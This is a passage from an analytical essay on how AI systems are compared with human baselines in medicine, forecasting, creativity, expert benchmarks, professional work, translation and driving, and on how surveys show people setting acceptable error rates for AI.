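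| Difficult journal cases, doctors with textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO did better than the doctors in every row of the table, but its advantage fell by more than half from the top row to the bottom. According to the article's subheading, the system was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors on rare diseases and in emergencies, but that ratio applies only to the difficult cases and only to doctors without references.

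Generalists may also be the wrong people to compare the AI with. 박, citing TechCrunch, notes that hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or to a team. Nori and colleagues similarly point out that a primary care doctor who suspects an undiagnosed cancer and sends the patient to an oncologist has done the job well without naming the exact disease. They ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with hospital teams, but they did not test any teams.

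A fair test would give new teams of specialists the same cases through the same interface. The original teams' results would not be enough, because the way the journal chose its cases would put their success rate near 100%, just as people can solve "100%" of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each case has an official diagnosis, so somebody presumably solved it, and a case that nobody solved would be much less likely to appear in the journal.

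For a patient in a remote town whose only doctor is a generalist, the relevant comparison is 36% against 83%, at least if the disease is rare. A patient in a large teaching hospital might have a team of specialists, and the study doesn't show whether MAI-DxO would beat them. Both patients also face an unknown risk of false alarms. None of the people in the 304 cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system finds a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. In primary care, where most patients don't have rare diseases, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more wrong diagnoses than right ones, as in the mammogram problem.

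The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and other research supports the same conclusion. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science* from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients. But diagnosing a written case correctly is only part of care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that the company plans a hospital study.

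### Forecasting against the public and against the best

Forecasting has the clearest record of AI overtaking one group of people and then catching up with another. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models for the probability of future events. It compares them with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The basic measure is the Brier score:

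Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench also adjusts scores for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

In autumn 2024, the median public forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. A year later it ranked 22nd, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In October 2025, then, the best models forecast better than the public but worse than the superforecasters.

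Both human scores come from the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the individuals. So models probably overtook the typical member of the public before they overtook the median public forecast.

But GPT-4.5's success relied heavily on human forecasts, so the comparison was partly between one group of people and another. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and on this version of the test the models were given the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts correlated with the market's at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

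Bastani and colleagues expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026, but this may have happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models with searches for recent news, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. In April, superforecasters still led 80.3 to 75.8 on those questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

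Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters who have not competed since 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is a good one. The newest systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, and the institute can link their scores only through older models that overlapped with both. The institute accepts that this method becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

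*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) suggests that a tie between Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's prediction-platform questions may mean only that each is about as accurate as the market. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. On these questions, 442 of them had done worse than the market price they were given, and none had clearly done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median had come closest to clearly beating it.

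Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI bots compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because the people were competing against the bots.

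Even so, the four highest-ranked individuals were all professionals, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Someone who wants the single best forecaster should therefore still hire a person, if they can tell in advance which one. There is little reason to prefer either of the two teams. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. He is less sure about conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

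### The average person and the most creative

Psychologists often measure creativity with short tasks, such as naming words that are as unrelated as possible or thinking of new uses for a household object. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) summarises a comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues between several models and 100,000 people. GPT-4 did better than people at naming unrelated words, but people did better at creative writing, measured by how well a story connects distant ideas.

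The same review covers a 2023 study by Haase and Hanel, who asked people and chatbots for new uses for objects. They found no overall difference in quality, but 9.4% of the people were more creative than the most creative chatbot. The best of these chatbots, all of which are now old, was well above the average person but below roughly the top tenth.

A newer test, in *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), gave a similar result. People and models made associations from the same starting words. The scores of 20 of the leading models were not detectably different from those of people in general. But the top-performing people scored higher than the models, with the best person at 0.8501 and the best model at 0.8251.

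Selecting the most creative people by their test scores makes their lead hard to measure, because it also selects people who had a lucky day. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If scores on two occasions have a correlation of 0.7, the same people should average only about 0.7 × 1.75 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on a retest. A model that reliably scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean would fall below the group's average on the first test and above it on the second. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the creative group in advance, for example from professional writers, or by testing everyone twice.

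How much the top tenth matters in practice depends on the job. Someone who needs a few ideas for a birthday party would otherwise rely on their own imagination, which is probably about average. An advertising agency tries to hire from the top tenth, and for most of its work a few of the best ideas matter more than a good average.

### Experts who know only their own field

David Rein and colleagues tested two groups of people on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that they published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent over half an hour on a typical question and could search the web. Guessing would get 25%. GPT-4 got 39%, slightly more than the skilled non-experts and far less than the experts.

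Models have since outscored the experts as well. Romero and colleagues report that leading models scored 85–88% by early 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test on which experts average about 70%. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because their own experts got them right and most of the outsiders got them wrong. This selection makes Diamond a good test of specialist knowledge, but it also means that the original groups' scores on it would exaggerate the gap between experts and everyone else.

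The expert baseline also belongs to no single person. Each expert answered questions only in their own field, while a model answers questions in all three. If a physicist got 65% in physics and 34% in each of the other fields, and the test had equal numbers of questions from each, the physicist's overall score would be:

(65 + 34 + 34) / 3 ≈ 44%

GPT-4's score of 39% was 26 points below that of a team with the right specialist for every question, but perhaps only about five points below that of one scientist working alone with a web browser.

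A model that is more accurate than experts on average may still be less useful to them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%.

Both groups also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which predictions to rely on. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced them and may be better at judging their own predictions.

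### Professionals, contractors and employees

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with working professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Most of the tasks ask for something an employer might want, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation. The professionals who created the tasks have an average of 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, another expert in the field ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

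In the first results, from 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in nearly half of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge*. In later results, the top model did so in about 74% of them.

These percentages count ties in the model's favour. If a model wins 40% of the comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45%, it does at least as well as the professionals 55% of the time, but they do at least as well as the model 60% of the time, so either could be described as ahead. This ambiguity matters less at 74%, because the professional's work was preferred in only about a quarter of the tasks.

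The latest rankings are less informative about people, because a lead over other models doesn't show how far any of them is ahead of a professional. Artificial Analysis, which tests models on its own version of GDPval, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. These are Elo scores, which depend on each model's results against the others. On the usual scale, a ten-point lead means Claude would beat Kimi about 51% of the time.

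In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a much less favourable result from tasks based on its own research work. None of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks, though two reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. An organisation that would otherwise have paid a contractor for that analysis might reasonably use one of those two models, but not if it wanted work of an employee's standard.

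This is consistent with GDPval, because a model's report can be better than a professional's and still fall short of what an employer wants if the professional's report falls short too. Epoch AI is also a specialised research group that can choose its staff carefully, so its employees may be much better at these tasks than a typical professional. GDPval gives a model one attempt at a predefined task, whereas part of an employee's job is to work out what needs doing and revise the work after criticism.

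Epoch AI's phrase "the standard it expects of its employees" doesn't describe quite the same thing as a measured human baseline. Good employees sometimes hand in work that falls short of that standard, and their manager sends it back. To find out how far the models are behind employees, Epoch AI could mix first drafts from both and have someone grade them without knowing who wrote which. Some of the employees' drafts would probably fail too.

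### Whose intelligence is general

Claims about AGI combine many results like these into one verdict, so it matters which people the AI is being compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg says AGI is here", presumably meaning Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Whether he was right depends on how AGI is defined.

Suppose a model attempts 100 varied mental tasks. It does better than a typical well-educated adult on 90 of them, better than the median person with the relevant skill on 60, and better than the best person in the world on five.

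*A Definition of AGI* compares a system with a well-educated adult. This model is close to that standard, and whether it qualifies depends on how much weight the remaining ten tasks carry. Morris and colleagues would compare it with skilled adults, and it reaches their "Competent" level on 60 tasks, which might be enough to call it competent in general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. If that range includes what the best scientists and artists can do, the model fails on 95 of the 100 tasks. The *Nature* comment's "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" could mean any of these standards, depending on which human does the tasks.

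The results from medicine and forecasting can't settle the question either, because MAI-DxO and Cassi's forecasting system are specialised arrangements of models. A claim about general intelligence requires one system that can do all the tasks.

A definition based on skilled adults also changes the comparison group from task to task. The model has to match doctors at diagnosis, translators at translation and programmers at programming. A doctor of median ability is usually a poor translator and may not be able to program at all, so the doctor would not be "Competent" in general by this standard. The standard may still be useful for deciding how much of the economy's work AI could do, since employers can hire a different specialist for each job. But it is an odd test of general intelligence, because no human would pass it.

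## How human baselines shape public judgements of AI

Patients and passengers have to decide how many mistakes they would accept from AI when a hospital or a taxi company wants to use it on them. This is a more practical question than which people an AI system has to match before it counts as intelligent, which scholars may disagree about. In medical surveys, respondents often want AI to make fewer mistakes than professionals do, but it is less clear that they hold AI to a higher standard than they would another person.

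### How many mistakes people will accept

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. One question described a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain and correctly refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies. Physicians required an AI doing the same job to refer 95, and the general public required 100. (The public's figure is presumably a median, because an average of 100 would mean that every single respondent demanded perfection.)

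The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need it, and both groups wanted the AI to reduce this to 50. If 100 emergency patients and 100 who don't need referral arrive, the nurse refers 150 people and misses 16 emergencies, while the public's ideal AI refers the same number and misses none. Rasmus Arvidsson explains in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it can report that everyone is ill. Respondents wanted fewer misses and fewer false alarms at once, which is much harder.

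They gave similar answers about sore throats and about detecting heart attacks from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But only 45% of the physicians (about 225) and 31% of the public (about 155) replied, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Hospital staff in a small Danish survey accepted fewer errors from AI than from people. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that their hospital in Copenhagen had begun using an AI to look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The AI got the first patient wrong, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. They asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The 44 staff in the main analysis accepted an average of 11.3% from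 people and 6.8% from AI.

Lenskjold and colleagues left out one person who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the average limits to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, so the limit would still be lower for AI. In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of such X-rays, and this AI on 13%. The human readers were therefore roughly at the limit that the staff set for them. The AI made almost twice as many errors as the staff would accept from it, based on the average that leaves out the one person.

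Specialists may expect AI to match the best in their profession. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16% of those invited. Of these, 52% wanted an AI that helps dermatologists with diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, a standard that nearly all the respondents would themselves fail. The respondents evidently considered who would do the work without AI, because only 38% wanted the same accuracy when non-specialist health workers used AI to screen for melanoma. Most of the others would accept an AI at least as good as the average dermatologist for that task.

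The answer options can also limit what a survey finds. *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* describes a questionnaire on what share of cancers an AI should detect. The options were 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, so respondents could not choose 100% or anything below 80%.

### Why the surveys disagree

The largest of these surveys, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), found no general double standard. It used a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany, who all answered questions about credit scoring by computer. The researchers then randomly assigned them to questions about either algorithms or human experts that judge job applicants, offenders' risk of reoffending, and whether people live healthily.

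Respondents thought algorithms got about 20–30% of cases wrong, but would accept only 5–7%. Their limits for human experts were not consistently different. People were slightly stricter with algorithms that select job applicants. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, whereas younger people accepted about four more from algorithms. An average over all ages can hide these opposite preferences.

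Accepting only low error rates can still mean accepting many false accusations. About 21 in 1,000 Germans default on a debt within a year. At the error rates that respondents accepted on average, a scoring system would catch 20 of those 21, but would also flag 58 of the 979 people who pay. Almost three-quarters of the people it flagged (58 of 78) would be people who pay. As in the mammogram problem, this happens because what the test looks for is rare. Probably few respondents realised that their answers implied this.

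The patients in Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, seemed to care much less about who made the decision than about whether it was right. Macular disease damages the centre of a person's vision, and doctors use scans to decide when to treat it again. Clinton and colleagues had 181 readers of a patient newsletter rank 13 scenarios, which differed in whether a human or an AI read the scan, the error rate, how soon the result came, and whether anyone checked it. From these rankings they estimated how much each feature mattered:

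- Error rate (5%, 10% or 20%): 34.4%
- Second reader (none, human or AI): 33.6%
- Time to a result: 21.1%
- Human or AI as first reader: 10.9%

On average, patients had almost no preference between a human and an AI as the first reader. Compared with no check, a human check of the result raised a scenario's desirability by 2.55 points and an AI check raised it by 2.39. Reducing errors from 20% to 5% raised it by 1.79. These weights depend on the options offered, so error rates would presumably have mattered much less if the options had been 5% and 6%. More than half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and several people commented that AI shouldn't be used at all.

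The surveys asked different questions, which explains part of the disagreement.

| Survey | Human performance shown | Required of AI | Required of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvidsson and colleagues, Sweden | 84 of 100 emergencies caught | 95 (physicians), 100 (public) | Not asked |
| Lenskjold and colleagues, Denmark | None | At most 6.8% errors | At most 11.3% errors |
| Partridge and colleagues, Australia | None | 52% wanted it to equal or beat the best dermatologist | Not asked |
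| Rebitschek and colleagues, Germany | None | At most 5–7% errors | No consistent difference |
| Clinton and colleagues, macular patients | None | Lower error rates preferred | No clear preference for a human first reader |

Most of the results would be consistent with each other if people want nearly perfect decisions from anyone, human or AI. A nurse who misses 16 emergencies in 100 makes far more errors than the German respondents would accept from experts in other fields. Some Swedish respondents may have seen that figure and wanted better care, and they might have asked a new nurse to catch all 100 too. The Swedish survey therefore shows that people want AI to do better than nurses currently do, but not that they hold AI to a higher standard than they would set for nurses.

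The Danish survey does show a double standard, but in circumstances that encouraged one. The same people answered both questions, starting with the one about humans, so they could easily compare their answers. They also worked with the humans they were judging, and the AI had just made a mistake. Each German respondent answered about either algorithms or experts in these fields, and few would have seen such an algorithm fail. That difference fits the research on algorithm aversion.

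### From a benchmark to a headline

Most people never read a benchmark paper and are more likely to see a chart with a line marked "human", or a headline about who won. The human score can come from very few people. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, for example, mentions a computer vision model that in 2015 beat estimated human performance at classifying objects. That estimate, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), was essentially one man's score. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. Another person, who had practised less, labelled 258 images and got 12% wrong.

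The researchers used one person's score as the human baseline, and a Microsoft model was said to have surpassed humans when it beat that score in early 2015, with an error rate of 4.94%. If they had used the score of the other person tested, Google's model would have surpassed humans the year before, with an error rate of 6.7%. Neither person's score shows how well a typical person would sort pictures into a thousand categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

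Humanity's Last Exam shows how news reports can judge an AI system against people even when there is no human baseline. The exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Specialists wrote questions on subjects such as the anatomy of hummingbirds and the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. The organisers tested each question on leading models and removed it if any of them answered correctly (Texas A&M University, 2026). ScienceBlog's *AI Scores 3% on the Hardest Test Humans Could Write* (2026) reports that models made more than 70,000 attempts during this screening. About 13,000 questions that the models could not answer went on to human reviewers.

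The models were therefore bound to do badly at first. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, at about 8%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.1% and GPT-4o got 2.7%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, so somebody who guessed on all of those and left the rest blank could expect to score up to about 5%. A guesser could therefore outscore GPT-4o without knowing more, because the organisers had removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer, but not the ones that a guesser would get right by luck.

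*Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026, when the early scores were a year old. A press notice by Byford, *AIs fail 'Humanity’s Last Exam' on the cutting edge of human knowledge*, gave the models "a fail mark" and put the highest score at 25.3%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) already reported a top score of 38.3%. By 12 February the top score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). ScienceBlog's headline of 25 February, "AI Scores 3%", presumably came from GPT-4o's result and understated the best model's score at the time by a factor of 16.

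"Failing" also suggests a pass mark, which the exam doesn't have. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* uses the word in its headline but later says that no single human could pass the whole exam. An ordinary person would probably get almost every question wrong if they couldn't guess the answer. A score of 25% is a failure for AI only by the standard of an imagined scholar who has mastered every subject.

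Live Science compares the models with human experts, who "score around 90% in their respective domains", but gives no source for that figure. Even if it is right, it describes a large team. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so a mathematician who got 90% of those questions right and nothing else would score:

0.90 × 0.41 ≈ 37%

That figure is slightly below the 38.3% the University of Sydney reported. It is generous, because few mathematicians could answer questions from every branch of mathematics, and a chemist or a classicist working alone would do much worse.

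The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with a 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Experts who answered those questions correctly would lose marks. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

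In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the full exam with tools. The models of early 2025 answered without tools, so part of the rise from 8% may come from looking things up. But 74.2% is still about twice the very generous estimate for a lone mathematician.

"Humanity's Last Exam" says that high accuracy on the exam would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but wouldn't by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do research independently. As scores rose, it still became tempting to treat a pass as evidence of general intelligence. The New York Times had introduced the exam in January 2025 under the headline "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out", and Live Science's headline suggested that acing it might point to the first signs of AGI.

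Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who wrote the University of Sydney's article, go further and argue that a good score on a bar exam predicts that a person will be a competent lawyer, but for an AI it measures only performance on the test. They are right that a test designed for people may not predict the same things about a machine. But if a high score is such weak evidence about a machine's intelligence, so is a low one, which makes the headline about AI failing much less interesting.

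Scientific American describes how people have repeatedly changed what counts as humanlike intelligence once a machine achieves it. Chess became less important to the discussion after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and GPT-4.5 drew little attention when it passed a Turing test in 2025. The choice of standard can also have financial consequences. Under an agreement from October 2025, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depends partly on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, which a panel of experts would have to confirm. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the panel would first have to decide which humans to compare the systems with.

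### Victories that shrank

Some headlines make AI look better than it is. Dirnagl (2025), in *AI in Medicine*, criticises reports that a chatbot "beats doctors at diagnosis". In the trial behind these reports, ChatGPT scored 92%, doctors scored 74%, and doctors who could use the chatbot scored 76%. The percentages were marks for diagnostic reasoning on a few written cases, not shares of patients correctly diagnosed. The headline also leaves out that access to the chatbot barely helped doctors.

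In other cases, researchers have re-examined the human baseline and found it too weak. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues (2018) had asked bilingual judges to rate translations one sentence at a time. The judges' ratings of the system and of professional translators were statistically indistinguishable.

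Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to judge the same translations. The raters had no significant preference for the human versions when judging how accurately isolated sentences conveyed the meaning, but they did when judging whole documents. Someone who sees a single sentence can't notice that a program has translated an app's name differently in the next paragraph.

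Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the same language, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Expert judges also saw a larger gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

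The judges, the context and the selection of sentences had changed in those few months, but Microsoft's system had not. "Human parity" had meant that bilingual judges couldn't tell the difference one sentence at a time. Today's models translate far better than the systems of 2018 and may well match professionals on such news stories.

GPT-4's result on the American bar exam shrank because of the comparison group. OpenAI announced in 2023 that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated exam, which put it around the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, noticed that this percentile seemed to come from exams held in February, when many of the candidates are people who have already failed. He estimated the percentile for the same score against other groups:

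- Test-takers in February: about the 90th percentile
- People taking the exam for the first time: about the 62nd
- People who passed: about the 48th

GPT-4 would still have passed the exam, and it did about as well as a typical successful candidate, which was remarkable in 2023. But "better than 90% of would-be lawyers" and "slightly below the median new lawyer" leave very different impressions. The correction hasn't fully displaced the original claim, and Scientific American still mentioned GPT-4's "top-decile score" in late 2025.

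### Telling people how accurate an AI is

It is difficult to tell how much such reports affect public opinion. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a poll in which 42% of Americans were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Models improved greatly over those two years, so opinion doesn't simply follow test scores. Researchers can isolate the effect of a score in experiments by showing different figures to different groups.

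Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people decide whether written statements were true, with help from what they believed was an AI lie detector. Half were told that it was right 54% of the time, little better than chance, and half that it was right 89% of the time. The researchers made sure its answers were as accurate as stated.

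People relied more on the better detector, but not enough. Loconte and colleagues measured how well the detector and the people using it separated truth from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 89% detector scored 0.90 by itself, and the people using it scored 0.76. They were especially reluctant to agree with the detector when it confidently classified someone as lying.

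Afterwards, participants compared the AI with the average human on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (the human is better). Those with the weak detector gave an average of 6.7, and those with the strong one 6.1. So even people who knew the AI was right 89% of the time thought, on average, that an ordinary human was slightly better, although decades of research show that people detect lies little better than chance. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy but not the average human's, and participants apparently assumed a figure for humans that was far too high.

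*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small experiment with a similar result. Participants got 37.0% of questions right by themselves and 49.8% after seeing answers from an AI they had been told was about 76% accurate. If the AI was that accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by copying all its answers. The AI's explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

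People don't always resist AI, though. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts corrected a deliberately wrong mark on a student's work. When the mark was too harsh, their final marks were 22% further from the right one if the original was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

Mentioning AI can also lower people's opinion of a professional, even when they have no information about accuracy. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence. The average rating was 3.85 points when AI was not mentioned, 3.58 when the physician used AI to choose treatments, and 3.71 when the physician used it only for administrative work. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI.

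Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing the effect of a human comparison. They asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits to have a rash examined by an AI. The visits differed in several ways, including how the AI compared with doctors. The percentages show how much each description raised the chance that people would choose a visit, compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner:

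| How the AI performed | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| About the same as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| About the same as a specialist | 24.8 |
| Better than a specialist | 32.5 |

Matching an ordinary general practitioner produced nearly three-fifths of the largest increase. Having a clinician present added about as much, 18.4 points. At the same price, participants preferred an AI that was better than a specialist, but they also found an AI at the level of an ordinary doctor much more attractive than one below it. This counts against the idea that only superhuman performance matters to patients. But every visit involved AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused it in favour of a doctor.

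In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients product labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about how the watch improved on usual care was among the four kinds that most increased trust, along with high accuracy, regulatory approval and a doctor's oversight.

Few experiments seem to have varied only the human performance figure given to participants. A direct test would tell everyone that an AI diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, but tell half of them that doctors get 70% right and the other half that doctors get 95% right. Bracic and colleagues changed the AI's standing relative to doctors, so their participants may have been responding to a better AI, a better result than a doctor's, or both. Until a study separates these effects, we can't say how much an accurate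 human baseline would change what people demand of AI. Loconte and colleagues' results suggest that it could matter most where people greatly overrate themselves.

### Driverless cars

The human baseline is easier to understand for driving than for language models, since it consists largely of crashes per mile. Surveys still find that people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about cars with human drivers and others about self-driving ones. To be equally accepted, the self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

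People's opinion of their own driving may explain part of this demand. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan report three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute the extreme safety demands they found partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. A woman who thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver would consider a car that is 40% safer than average less safe than driving herself. She would be right if her estimate were accurate. But most drivers can't be much better than the median driver, so many of them are comparing the car with an inflated estimate of their own driving.

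Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has a long enough record to compare with these demands. Fortune (November 2026), in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans", reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which makes them:

1 / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 5.6 times as safe

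An 82% reduction in injury crashes is slightly better than the four to five times safer that Liu and colleagues' respondents found tolerable, and far short of a hundred times. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues didn't ask about injury crashes in American cities. The reduction is also weak evidence about deaths. At the American rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to have about three in 270 million miles, too few to measure an 82% reduction reliably.

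Waymo's mistakes drew a strong reaction despite its good record. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, according to "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (Carscoops, November 2026).

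A state wouldn't take every other driver off the freeway because some people ignored closures, but the regulators were reacting to a particular fault that could recur whatever the average crash rate was. That average mostly describes past driving under ordinary conditions. It doesn't show whether a fleet will obey the police at a roadblock, and it would hardly change if a few cars didn't.

Passengers seem less worried than the surveys or headlines suggest. A week after the ban, Waymo was still providing more than half a million weekly rides on city streets. These passengers chose to ride, so the figure doesn't measure the views of people who would refuse, or of pedestrians and other drivers, who had no choice about sharing the road with the cars.

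## When it is right to ask more of AI than of the average person

Many people want AI to make fewer mistakes than humans do, but that doesn't show that we should hold it to a stricter standard. Several arguments do support one, though some of them are better arguments for watching AI closely, or for making somebody responsible for it, than for requiring it to be more accurate.

The simplest reason to ask more of AI than of the average person is that AI would often replace a professional. But this only holds AI to the same standard as a person doing that job, since a hospital wouldn't let a typical adult read X-rays either.

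It also doesn't show that AI should be better than the average professional. Half of radiologists are below the median for their profession, and hospitals still employ them, so a hospital that insists on AI as good as the median radiologist is stricter with the AI than with many of its staff. The hospital may have a good reason, though, because a weak AI system could misread every patient's scans, not only those assigned to one radiologist.

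### One mistake repeated a thousand times

Suppose that a thousand clinicians see one patient each, and that each has a 10% chance of making a mistake, independently of the others. They will make 100 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

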